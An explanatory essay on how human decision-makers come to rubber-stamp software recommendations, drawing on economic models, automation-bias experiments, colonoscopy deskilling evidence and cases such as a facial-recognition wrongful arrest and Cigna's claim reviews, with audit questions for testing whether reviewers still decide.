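# Authority erosion in human-automation systems, and decision gates that require an explicit human choice

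## What it means for a person to decide when a machine recommends

Many organisations now split a decision between software and a person. The software examines a case and recommends an outcome, and an official, doctor or manager with the power to decide accepts or rejects it. This is meant to keep a person in charge. Over time, though, that person may come to accept almost everything the software recommends, until their power to decide is only formal. *Authority erosion* is a name for this process. One common defence against it is a *decision gate*, a point where work stops until a named person makes a choice.

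A lawsuit in Kentucky concerns a decision of this kind. In August 2024 a man tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence, and a police detective ran a picture from the bank's security camera through facial recognition software. *FEDERAL JUDGE RULES DETECTIVE CAN BE SUED FOR JAILING MAN* (2026), from the newsletter Uniting Now, reports that the software returned two candidates: an old booking photo of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and the Facebook profile of a different man. The detective chose Osorio, for reasons the lawsuit does not explain, and Osorio went to jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued, and in November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's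 *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The suit is at an early stage, so what the detective did and failed to do is still Osorio's allegation.

Formally, the detective decided to arrest Osorio. Osorio's complaint cites a department policy under which a match is only an investigative lead and cannot establish anyone's identity, so the software had no authority to make that decision. The judge also treated the detective as answerable, and declined at this stage to grant the immunity that would have ended the suit. But if the allegations are true, the detective only picked one of two faces, and everything that pointed to Osorio in particular came from the software.

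CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports that over a dozen wrongful arrests have been linked to facial recognition in recent years. In Britain, police inspectors reported in November 2026 that some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence and not evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which cites the Guardian. The inspectors found officers relying too heavily on matches in only a small number of cases. But an officer who does not know that a match needs corroborating is unlikely to use the discretion that the rule reserves for officers.

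### Formal and real authority

Economists had terms for this split well before the software existed. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines *formal authority* as the right to decide and *real authority* as effective control over decisions. Its examples come from companies and governments. Shareholders, for instance, have formal authority over a board of directors, but the top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what the company's divisions propose.

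A superior with formal authority can always reverse a subordinate's choice. But in Aghion and Tirole's model of how much effort each side puts into learning about the options, a superior who knows little will accept the subordinate's proposal for fear of picking something worse. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority. The same happens when a superior has too many decisions to learn about each one, and so approves many proposals they would have rejected with better information.

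In this account, rubber-stamping is the superior's best option given what the superior knows, so it need not reflect laziness or weakness. A caseworker or detective who approves nearly everything may likewise be responding sensibly to having three minutes and no independent source of information. The distinction between the right to decide and control over the decision still applies when software makes the recommendation, though the analogy is imperfect. Aghion and Tirole's subordinate has private interests, such as an easier job or a better career, and those are why his proposals sometimes suit the superior badly. Software can recommend the wrong thing through error, or because its buyer set it up to pursue something other than what the decider cares about.

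Whoever chooses the evidence and alternatives that a decider sees also has real authority. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) point out in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* that this person can shape a decision without any right to approve it. They write about laboratories where AI systems propose hypotheses and experiments, but their conditions for a real approval would also suit a police station. The approver must be able to inspect the relevant evidence and objections, request further checks, and override the recommendation or pass it up the hierarchy. They warn that the checkpoint may otherwise become "ceremonial".

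These conditions are necessary, but the Kentucky case suggests they are not enough. A detective can normally compare the two photographs side by side, call Nebraska and decline to make an arrest. Osorio complains that the detective had these means and did not use them. So a person has real authority over a decision only if they can find out enough to disagree, and sometimes do find out.

### Older and newer names for the pattern

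"Authority erosion" is a descriptive label, not a standard technical term. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have long examined the same behaviour under two other names.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated cue instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. *Metis AI* (2026), a paper on tasks that resist full automation, summarizes the research as showing a persistent pattern of overseers accepting recommendations uncritically, including wrong ones. *Complacency* means checking an automated system less than its actual error rate warrants. A clerk who approves a system's output unread is probably not complacent if the system errs once in ten million cases, but very likely is if it errs once in thirty.

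The terms overlap, and an official who never opens the supporting documents may show both. Only one applies when an official opens a payslip, sees an income that contradicts the software's figure, and follows the software anyway. That official checked the evidence but failed to weigh it properly, so more time for checking would not have helped.

Both tendencies can occur while a person still has the right to decide. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) notes, in reviewing earlier work, that bias, overreliance and complacency arise even under formal human authority. A person can show automation bias on the first day with a new system, whereas erosion is a change over weeks or years in how much that person contributes. A single arrest therefore cannot establish erosion. That would require knowing what the Florence detective did with earlier matches, and whether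 checking them was once a habit.

Critics of such arrangements mostly call them rubber-stamping. They mean it as a reproach, whereas Aghion and Tirole used the term to describe a rational choice. *Metis AI* borrows "warm body in the loop" from a legal commentary. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses "fictional human oversight" for an arrangement that appears to give the reviewer control, though the reviewer lacks the time, expertise, evidence or authority to exercise it. *Human Authority in the Age of Intelligent Systems*, a 2026 conference paper, refers to "degraded human decision authority" and proposes a Human Authority Index to assess it. Authors are still coining terms, which makes the literature harder to search, since most of the experimental evidence appears under "automation bias" and "complacency".

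### Levels of automation

Systems differ in how much a person has to do before a machine's preference takes effect. The standard way to describe this variation is the scale of ten *levels of automation* in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). It runs from the human doing everything to the machine performing the whole task without direction. Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that the scale was a reply to the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance, but it was never intended to.

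Only four of the levels matter when a person decides on a machine's recommendations. In a benefits office, for example, software might read each claim while a caseworker has the formal authority to decide it.

| Level | What the caseworker meets | If the caseworker does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The machine offers options | A list: award, refuse, or ask for a payslip | No decision |
| The machine suggests one option | The same list with "refuse" marked as recommended | No decision |
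| The machine acts if the person approves | A finished refusal letter and a button that sends it | No decision, and the letter waits |
| The machine acts unless the person vetoes | A notice that the refusal letter goes out on Friday | The refusal takes effect |

In *management by consent*, the machine acts only after a person agrees, while in *management by exception*, it acts unless a person objects in time. Further down the table, following the machine takes less effort, going from making a choice to confirming one to doing nothing, while disagreeing takes the same effort or more.

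All four have "a human in the loop". A vendor could truthfully apply the phrase both to a system that lists possibilities and leaves the rest to the caseworker and to one that refuses claims every Friday while the caseworker is on leave. Some authors use the words more strictly. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) places a person "on the loop" if the process runs to its end by default and the person can only step in to prevent or change the result. It compares such a person to a switch rather than a gate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a human "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews aggregate results. The stricter usage is worth adopting in a contract or specification, where whether a process waits for consent or proceeds unless someone intervenes determines what happens when nobody answers. It would still put the caseworker who reads every file in the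 same category as one who clicks "approve" all morning, because it sorts processes by what they require of a person, not by what the person does.

The level of automation also depends on workplace rules. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) compares two workplaces that receive identical recommendations. In the first, staff may question the recommendations, and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In the second, the recommendations are default assignments, and an employee who wants to depart from one has to justify it. This rule moves the second workplace towards management by exception without any change to the code.

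A low level of automation does not guarantee that a person has real authority, either. The facial recognition software in Florence ranked near the top of the table, among the low levels, because it produced two candidates and could not arrest anyone. The detective allegedly treated one of the candidates as the answer. A supervisor with only a veto, however, may control outcomes effectively by investigating doubtful cases and using the veto. Sheridan and Verplank's scale describes how a design divides labour, so finding out who has real authority requires looking at how people use the design.

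### A benefits office in numbers

Arguments about review tend to stay vague until someone counts the cases and the hours, so the benefits office example will use invented figures.

The office receives 1,000 machine recommendations a week. Of these, 30 (3%) are wrong, meaning that a careful official with the complete file would have decided otherwise. The office works by consent, so no recommendation takes effect until a caseworker approves it. Two caseworkers each have 30 hours a week for reviewing. Together they have 3,600 minutes for 1,000 recommendations, or 3.6 minutes per recommendation if they divide their time evenly.

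Three rates describe what the caseworkers do with the recommendations. The *acceptance rate* is the share of all recommendations that they accept. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong recommendations that they reject, and the *false rejection rate* is the share of correct recommendations that they reject. Suppose that in one week they turn down 40 recommendations, of which 12 were wrong and 28 were correct:

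- acceptance rate: 960 of 1,000, or 96%
- catch rate: 12 of 30, or 40%
- false rejection rate: 28 of 970, or about 2.9%

That week, 18 wrong recommendations went through with a caseworker's approval, and 28 claimants had a correct recommendation overturned or at least delayed.

The office can calculate the acceptance rate from its records, but not the catch rate, because it doesn't know which 30 recommendations were wrong and relies on the caseworkers to find them. A high acceptance rate isn't necessarily a bad sign. Two caseworkers who made no mistakes would reject only the 30 wrong recommendations and accept 97% of the total, slightly more than the pair who missed 18 accepted.

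Designers have three main responses to authority erosion. They can install a *hard gate*, a decision gate that the system enforces, so that silence, delay or a default never counts as a choice. They can replace the single recommendation with an *option display*, which lists several courses of action, gives the evidence for and against each, and marks none as preferred. Or they can leave the recommendations as they are, monitor acceptance rates, and review the work of any person or team that has begun to approve almost every recommendation.

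## How repeated acceptance empties a person's authority

A new caseworker at a benefits office will probably open the file behind each recommendation at first. The file usually confirms the recommendation, because 97% of them are correct. After a few weeks the caseworker opens fewer files and reads them less closely. Some wrong recommendations now go through, but the caseworker rarely hears about them, because a claimant may give up after a wrong refusal or appeal to a different department. With less practice at working out entitlements from the documents, the caseworker takes longer over each check and catches fewer errors. Meanwhile, managers see the office clearing cases quickly and set next year's staffing and deadlines to match. By then, a caseworker who wanted to go back to reading every file would not have the time.

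Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe a similar loop among people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little direction. They summarize it as "oversight degrades the overseer". Users who have to approve one request after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. Their position paper relies on other people's studies, which provide good experimental evidence that checking declines but weaker evidence that skill fades. The part about staffing is mostly inference.

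### When checking stops paying

Suppose a proper check of one recommendation takes 10 minutes and finds 80% of errors, and each error found saves the office 600 minutes of later appeals and corrections. If a share *p* of recommendations is wrong, a check saves an average of 0.8 × 600 × *p*, or 480*p*, minutes. This is more than the 10 minutes it takes when *p* is above 1/48, or about 2.1%. At the office's actual error rate of 3%, a check saves an average of 14.4 minutes, which is 4.4 minutes more than it takes.

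But the caseworker has to estimate the error rate from experience. Suppose they start by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely (a *uniform prior*), and count each case in which they find no error as correct. After *n* such cases in a row, their estimate is 1/(*n* + 2). After 46 cases it reaches 1/48, and checking no longer seems worth the time.

At a true error rate of 3%, each check has a 2.4% chance of finding an error (80% of 3%). About a third of reviewers would therefore find nothing in their first 46 checks (0.976 to the power of 46 is about 33%) and stop, even though checking is still worthwhile. Finding an error early only delays the problem, because a reviewer who has found exactly one stops after 94 cases. If everyone kept applying this rule indefinitely, about three-quarters would eventually stop.

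Counting every case without a discovered error as correct is a mistake, but avoiding it doesn't help much. A reviewer who allowed for the errors that checks miss would wait for 58 clean cases before stopping, and about a quarter of such reviewers would get them in their first 58 checks. The main problem is that a reviewer can't distinguish an error rate of 3% from one of 1%, at which stopping would be the right decision, after only a few dozen cases. At 1%, 69% of reviewers would find no errors in their first 46 checks, which is only about twice the share at 3%.

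Nothing in the process then corrects the reviewers who stopped checking too early. A reviewer who overestimates the error rate keeps checking and gradually corrects the estimate, but one who underestimates it stops collecting the evidence that would correct it. If a software update later raised the error rate to 10%, a reviewer who had stopped checking would still believe it was about 2%. Complaints could correct that belief, but only if someone sends them back to the person who approved the case. The office can't find the problem in its records either, because an approval looks the same whether or not the reviewer checked the case. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may use human feedback to train the next version of a system, in which case careless approvals could reinforce the errors.

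Real caseworkers don't calculate like this, and they reduce their checks gradually instead of stopping all at once. But the example shows that a conscientious person trying to save the office time can end up approving everything.

### Why better advice reduces effort

The caseworker in that example went wrong by misjudging the software. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the overseer knows exactly how good the adviser is but still checks less as the adviser improves.

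The overseer, whom they call the principal, chooses how much effort to put into learning about the options. Effort *E* is the probability that she finds out which option is best for her, and it costs her *g*(*E*), which rises more and more steeply. Her adviser, the agent, knows the options with probability *e*. The principal gets a benefit *B* from her own favourite option and, on average, α*B* from the agent's favourite. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how well their interests agree. Her expected payoff is:

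*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*(*E*)

The first term covers the cases where she finds out for herself and picks the best option. In the second, she doesn't know but the agent does, so she approves his proposal. Her payoff is highest where a little more effort would bring in exactly as much as it costs:

(1 − α*e*)*B* = *g*′(*E*)

The left side is what she gains from knowing the options herself instead of relying on the agent. This gain shrinks if the agent is better informed (higher *e*) or has goals closer to hers (higher α). Since the marginal cost *g*′ rises with effort, her best level of effort then falls.

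If the cost of effort is *BE*²/2, the principal's best effort is 1 − α*e*. When the agent knows the options half the time and α is 0.6, her effort is 0.7, meaning she knows the options in 70% of cases. If both of the agent's figures rise to 0.9, her effort drops to 0.19, so she knows the options in only 19% of cases and most of the real authority passes to the agent. She is right to reduce her effort, because her payoff rises from about 0.55*B* to 0.83*B*.

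Software differs from the agent in this model in two ways that make light supervision less attractive. In the model, an agent who knows nothing admits it and recommends doing nothing, so a principal who approves a proposal unread is never approving a guess. But the benefits office gets a recommendation for every case, including those the software handles badly. A human agent also shows more initiative when the principal interferes less, because he expects her to overrule him less often. Supervising a program lightly doesn't bring this benefit.

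Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt the model to an organisation that employs both a person and an AI. Here *E* stands for the AI's reliability, meaning the probability that it identifies the organisation's best option, and *e* is the person's effort. The person gets a benefit *b* from their own favourite option and β*b* from the organisation's favourite, with β at most 1. Their effort then satisfies one of two conditions:

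- if the person has the final decision: (1 − β*E*)*b* = *g*′(*e*)
- if the AI has the final decision: (1 − *E*)*b* = *g*′(*e*)

People try at least as hard when they have the final decision as when the AI has it, which is an argument for leaving it with them. But in both cases they try less as the AI becomes more reliable. Athey and colleagues call this falling "asleep at the wheel".

The organisation can end up worse off as a result. Under their simplest cost function, a person whose interests match the organisation's perfectly would learn everything without an AI, and the organisation would get the full benefit *B*. An AI that finds the answer half the time halves the person's effort, and the organisation's expected benefit falls to 0.75*B*. Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may sometimes prefer a less reliable AI than it could have, or even an "antagonistic" one whose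 choices its staff would dislike enough to do their own research. They chose the cost function for convenience and did not estimate it from workplace data, so the 25% loss is only an illustration. A benefits office could hardly defend making its software worse on purpose, since claimants would suffer from the extra errors.

Aghion and Tirole's principal gains by checking less. She saves her own effort and bears the consequences of any mistakes herself. Athey and colleagues' employee also saves effort by checking less, but the organisation bears most of the consequences, so it can lose. Caseworkers are usually in the employee's position. Skipping a check saves them 10 minutes, while a missed error takes up 600 minutes of the appeals staff's time and may cost a claimant several weeks' income.

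### Attention and rare errors

These models treat checking as a deliberate choice. In experiments, people's checking also gets worse without any apparent decision to check less, sometimes within half an hour.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports an experiment in which 40 people used a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to spot the ones it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, at a high or a low level, for some participants and alternated between low and high every 10 minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine detected substantially fewer of the malfunctions it missed than people with the variable one.

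Participants detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, however reliable the routine was. So those who also had to steer could still monitor, but had probably turned their attention to the tasks that seemed to need it more. A caseworker with a ringing phone and a queue at the counter is in much the same position. A vendor's test in which reviewers do nothing but review may therefore be a poor guide to how they will perform in a busy office.

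Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for targets in pictures somewhat like airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The researchers proposed that after many pictures without a target, people give up each search sooner, before they have time to find one.

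In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff suspected that people noticed many rare targets, but only after pressing the "nothing there" key out of habit. They had 20 young adults look for tools among other objects and let half of them correct their previous answer.

| Pictures with a target | Missed, no corrections allowed | Missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
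| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Corrections removed most of the extra misses, so a way to take back the last approval might catch many slips in any review that consists of pressing "approve" hundreds of times a day. It would probably help less in slower work. Fleck and Mitroff's participants took under three seconds per picture on average, while radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray.

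Researchers used to disagree about whether rarity affects trained professionals. Fleck and Mitroff cite a 2003 study of radiologists that found no significant effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that later studies did find the effect in radiologists and airport screeners, and that much of the research on countering it has found it hard to reduce.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It separated people's ability to tell a target from a non-target (*sensitivity*) from the amount of evidence they want before they report a target (the *criterion*). The rarity of targets had no reliable effect on sensitivity, but it made the criterion much stricter, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the true figure may be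 lower. If this carries over to the benefits office, caseworkers can still recognise a wrong recommendation when errors are rare, but they need stronger grounds before they will call it wrong. Training them to recognise errors might then achieve little by itself.

Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift in experiments where people learned after every picture whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Most workplaces give no such immediate feedback, so Caruso and colleagues think laboratory studies may overestimate the problem. However, Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback and still saw miss rates like those reported in 2005. All these experiments used pictures, which are quicker to scan than a benefits file is to read, so the percentages are unlikely to transfer exactly.

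People may miss a rare type of error even when errors overall are fairly common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. In the benefits office, a mistake that affects one case in a thousand appears about once a week. Caseworkers who reliably catch wrong income figures could still miss it most of the time.

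### Whether skill fades

Lost skill takes longer to recover than lost attention. The most discussed recent evidence on skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the tool was active only on some days. The study compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The same 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, carried out both sets. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) before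 the introduction and in 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

If doctors who use AI get worse at working without it, some of the benefit measured in earlier trials might come from a decline in the unaided comparison group. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. In the Polish centres, detection was also higher with AI (25.3%) than without it in the same period (22.4%), but both rates were below the 28.4% recorded before AI was introduced. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, finds it hard to attribute the trial benefit to such a decline without knowing whether the unaided doctors in each trial had been using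 AI at other times.

The study has serious weaknesses. It compares two periods without a control group of centres that never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the result. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), thinks this extra workload may have contributed to the drop. Zhou points out that the study did not record how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which strongly affects how much they find, and that it doesn't make clear whether the later patients examined without AI were chosen at random. The fall was also largest in the centres that had started with the highest detection rates, which the researchers acknowledge could be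 regression to the mean. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before.

Even if the AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. These doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and it would be surprising if they lost much of their skill in three months. They may have searched less carefully because they had grown used to a machine searching with them. Budzyń and colleagues, who ran the study, suggest that relying on AI makes doctors less motivated and less focused when they work without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter with the same title as the study, offers a kinder interpretation, "skill reallocation". On this view, doctors practise less what the tool does reliably and turn their attention elsewhere, which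 becomes dangerous only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the tool fails or misleads. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for proper trials.

The study gives good reason to measure how people perform without their software, but it is a poor basis for predicting how much worse they will get. It didn't test whether doctors accept wrong suggestions, so it is relevant to their ability to disagree with a machine, not their willingness to do so.

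### What it costs to disagree

A person may check a case, conclude that the recommendation is probably wrong, and follow it anyway. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, explain this by the extra penalty for making a mistake against advice. For example, a judge who releases a defendant after the software recommended jail may face an audit or a public outcry if the defendant then commits a crime. McLaughlin and Spiess add that people tend to feel losses more strongly than gains relative to some reference point, and that a recommendation can become that point.

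In their model the judge chooses between a safe action (jail) and a risky one (release). Jailing someone who would have caused no trouble costs *c*₁, and releasing someone who goes on to offend or fails to appear in court costs *c*₂. A judge who weighs only these costs releases the defendant if the probability of trouble is at most:

*c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂)

If the software has recommended jail, a release that goes wrong costs the judge an additional amount Δ, and the threshold drops to:

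*c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + Δ)

Say *c*₁ is 1 and *c*₂ is 4, so that the judge would normally release anyone with a risk of up to 20%. If Δ is 5, the limit falls to 10%. Suppose the judge puts a defendant's risk at 15%, after accounting for any information in the software's recommendation. On the merits this defendant should go free, but the judge follows the recommendation and jails them.

The judge has already worked out the right answer, so a smaller Δ would help, or in some cases no recommendation at all. McLaughlin and Spiess show that software can improve decisions by giving no recommendation when its prediction is least certain, even though this withholds some information. Their argument is theoretical, but they cite a 2023 study by Albright, which found that recommendations changed how judges weighed risks in bail decisions.

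The penalty for rejecting a recommendation probably grows as acceptance spreads. A rejection is routine in an office where caseworkers reject one recommendation in ten, but if the whole office rejects only one in 500, whoever makes that rejection can expect questions from a supervisor. An approval that turns out badly attracts less blame, since any colleague would have approved it too.

Routine acceptance can lead to staffing cuts that leave even less time for checking. Checking all 1,000 weekly recommendations for 10 minutes each would take 10,000 minutes, and the office's two caseworkers have 3,600 between them. But if they get used to approving a case in one minute, a single caseworker can clear the week's work in about 17 hours. A manager who looks only at output might then decide not to replace the other one when they leave, and the remaining caseworker would have 1.8 minutes per case.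 Tight deadlines have a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors who get involved only once the annual report arrives, when they usually have to rubber-stamp it. A caseworker who has stopped checking could start again before the staffing changes, but afterwards they would need a bigger budget or a longer deadline, which they can't grant themselves.

### Justified trust

A high acceptance rate is not a fault in itself. If only 1% of the office's recommendations were wrong, a 10-minute check would save an average of 4.8 minutes, and a caseworker who checked every recommendation would waste time that other claimants need. People can also reject good advice out of distrust, which harms claimants too.

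How much trust is justified depends on the stakes as well as the error rate. The threshold of 1/48 assumed that finding an error saves 600 minutes. If it saved 6,000, checking would save time overall at any error rate above 1/480, and approving cases unread at an error rate of 1% would be complacent. The calculation also counts only the office's time, not the harm a wrong refusal does to the claimant, so the true threshold is almost certainly lower.

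A caseworker who stops checking after 46 clean cases can't tell from those cases alone whether the software is good enough to justify stopping. Trust is better founded when it rests on more than the reviewer's own experience, such as a careful second examination of a random sample of approved cases. It also has to be able to change. Suppose two offices each accept 99% of recommendations from software that errs once in 200 cases. One re-examines a sample every month, and the other has stopped looking. If an update raises the error rate to 5%, the first office has a good chance of noticing within a month or two and can start checking again. The second will probably go on accepting 99%.

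## Checking whether people in an existing system still decide

People who suspect that an office has stopped making its own decisions usually ask first how often it accepts the system's recommendations, because the records already contain that rate. Police in Spain use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. A 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation found that officers followed VioGén's recommendations in 95% of cases, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025). The paper notes that such a figure may reflect trust in the tool, but also raises doubts about whether the officers judge for themselves.

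The figure is compatible with both, since even officers who made no mistakes would accept nearly all of an accurate system's assessments. But if VioGén were right in only 80% of cases, officers would be approving a wrong assessment in at least 15 of every 100 cases.

To tell these situations apart, an auditor has to look at the conditions in which people accept recommendations:

1. Does the reviewer have evidence beyond the machine's own account?
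2. Is there enough time to use it?
3. Is the reviewer competent to judge it?
4. Does the reviewer have the power to refuse?
5. Does refusing cost the reviewer more than accepting?

The order matters because a bad answer to one question makes the later ones less important. More time doesn't help a reviewer who has only the recommendation to read, and the power to refuse is of little use to someone who can't judge the case. Most of the answers come from the system's logs and from sitting next to a reviewer for an afternoon. Written procedures are weaker evidence, since they describe what should happen.

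### Evidence beyond the machine's account

A reviewer needs a way to tell when the machine is wrong. In the benefits office this might be a payslip, the claim form or a phone call to the claimant. An auditor can pick recent approvals at random and look up which documents the caseworker could see and which they opened. It is a bad sign if everything on the screen came from the software, such as a score, a summary or an explanation, or if the full file is one click away but the log shows that caseworkers rarely open it.

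Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* describes two tools that the UK Home Office uses for asylum claims, both built on the language model GPT-4o. One answers caseworkers' questions about country policy and has been in full use since July 2025. The other summarises transcripts of asylum interviews and was introduced in April 2026. Both write new text instead of retrieving existing text, so they can leave out facts that matter to the decision, and a caseworker who reads only the summary can't notice an omission. EIN, an immigration law information service, reports on a legal opinion that the tools may breach duties of procedural fairness, data protection and equality.

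The campaigners have identified a risk, but they have not shown that caseworkers skip the transcripts. The Home Office could find out whether they do by comparing the number of summaries its staff read with the number of transcripts they opened.

An explanation from the software doesn't count as separate evidence, because it comes from the same source as the recommendation and an error in one can easily carry over into the other. The TechDispatch lists the belief that explanations improve oversight as a mistaken assumption, and cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. The clinicians chose significantly worse treatments when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. The TechDispatch also cites research which found that well-designed explanations can reduce overreliance.

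Auditors should also ask what other tools reviewers use. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a 404 Media report about contractors whose job was to grade answers from OpenAI's models. Several lost that job because they had AI do the grading, though officially a person had assessed every answer.

### Enough time

The simplest test is to divide the reviewers' hours by the number of cases and compare the result with the time a careful review takes, which an auditor can estimate by timing an experienced reviewer on a few complete files. The average can mislead, because an office that reads a third of its files properly and approves the rest without reading them may have the same average as one that skims them all. The auditor can use the log to see how long people spent on each case. It is a bad sign if many approvals took less time than it takes to read the evidence, or if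 reviewers have a button that approves many cases at once.

The best-known case is PxDx, a system that the American health insurer Cigna uses to review some claims. In March 2023 ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had used it to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, according to Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took 10 seconds to sign off a batch of 50. If so, the doctors were approving denials in batches without opening the patients' files, rather than looking at each claim very quickly.

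Cigna disputes this. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong report that the company told ProPublica their reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that the system speeds up payment for certain routine screenings. Cigna also called it "incorrect" to say that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. After patients sued, the company added that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx, as Hilton reports in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*.

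If matching a procedure to a diagnosis code takes no medical judgement, as a defender of very short reviews could argue, then the doctor's signature adds nothing and the insurer might as well tell patients that a computer rejected their claim.

The lawsuit has not yet established how the doctors worked. According to Courthouse News, a federal judge allowed claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty to proceed in March 2025, given Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care. He dismissed the claims for wrongly denied benefits but let the patients amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). The two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, and Cigna had by then handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to a joint filing in *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp* (2026).

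Review time is best treated as a lower limit, below which a real review is impossible. A fast approval can be careful if the question is simple. The TechDispatch compares checking that a picture shows a person driving, which takes a moment, with judging whether that driver is breaking the law. A slow approval doesn't prove that anyone read the file, since it can stay open while the reviewer is away.

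### The competence to judge

Reviewers need to understand both the subject and the software. Training records and job descriptions usually cover the subject. To test their knowledge of the software, an auditor can ask a reviewer to describe a kind of mistake the system tends to make and how it would look in a file. A reviewer who can't describe one is unlikely to be looking for any.

The Basque Country has used a risk score called EPV-R since 2010 to estimate the likelihood of severe violence by a partner. Police officers received it first, and judges later. The TechDispatch, drawing on a 2025 article by Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García Marcos, reports that both groups often lacked the training to interpret the score and were unsure how to use it in their decisions. Some followed it uncritically. Even a judge who is qualified to decide domestic violence cases can't tell how much weight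 to give a score without knowing what it is based on and how often it is wrong.

Subject expertise does not reliably prevent automation bias. In an experiment with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms, published in *Radiology* in 2023, wrong suggestions from an AI system significantly lowered the accuracy of radiologists at every level of experience. The TechDispatch recommends training operators on real examples of the system's failures, because research has found that seeing failures during training can reduce automation bias. A training course that shows only the system's successes is therefore a warning sign.

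Some systems would fail this question no matter who staffed them. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that organisations install automation because it does a job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check its work. The operator can judge only whether the result looks broadly acceptable. More training won't change this if a score combines hundreds of variables in a way no one can reproduce.

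### The power to refuse

Most systems have a reject button. An auditor should find out how many rejections took effect, how many a manager reversed, and whether anyone has told staff to stop rejecting cases. Logs rarely record such instructions, so the auditor needs to talk to reviewers confidentially. It is a bad sign if rejections need a supervisor's signature but approvals don't, or if rejected cases go to a colleague who approves them.

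From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, each with a different level of support. Advisers had the authority to change a person's category, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities, according to the TechDispatch. The advisers also had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines on when to intervene. An auditor who checked only the written rules would have rated these offices well on power to refuse.

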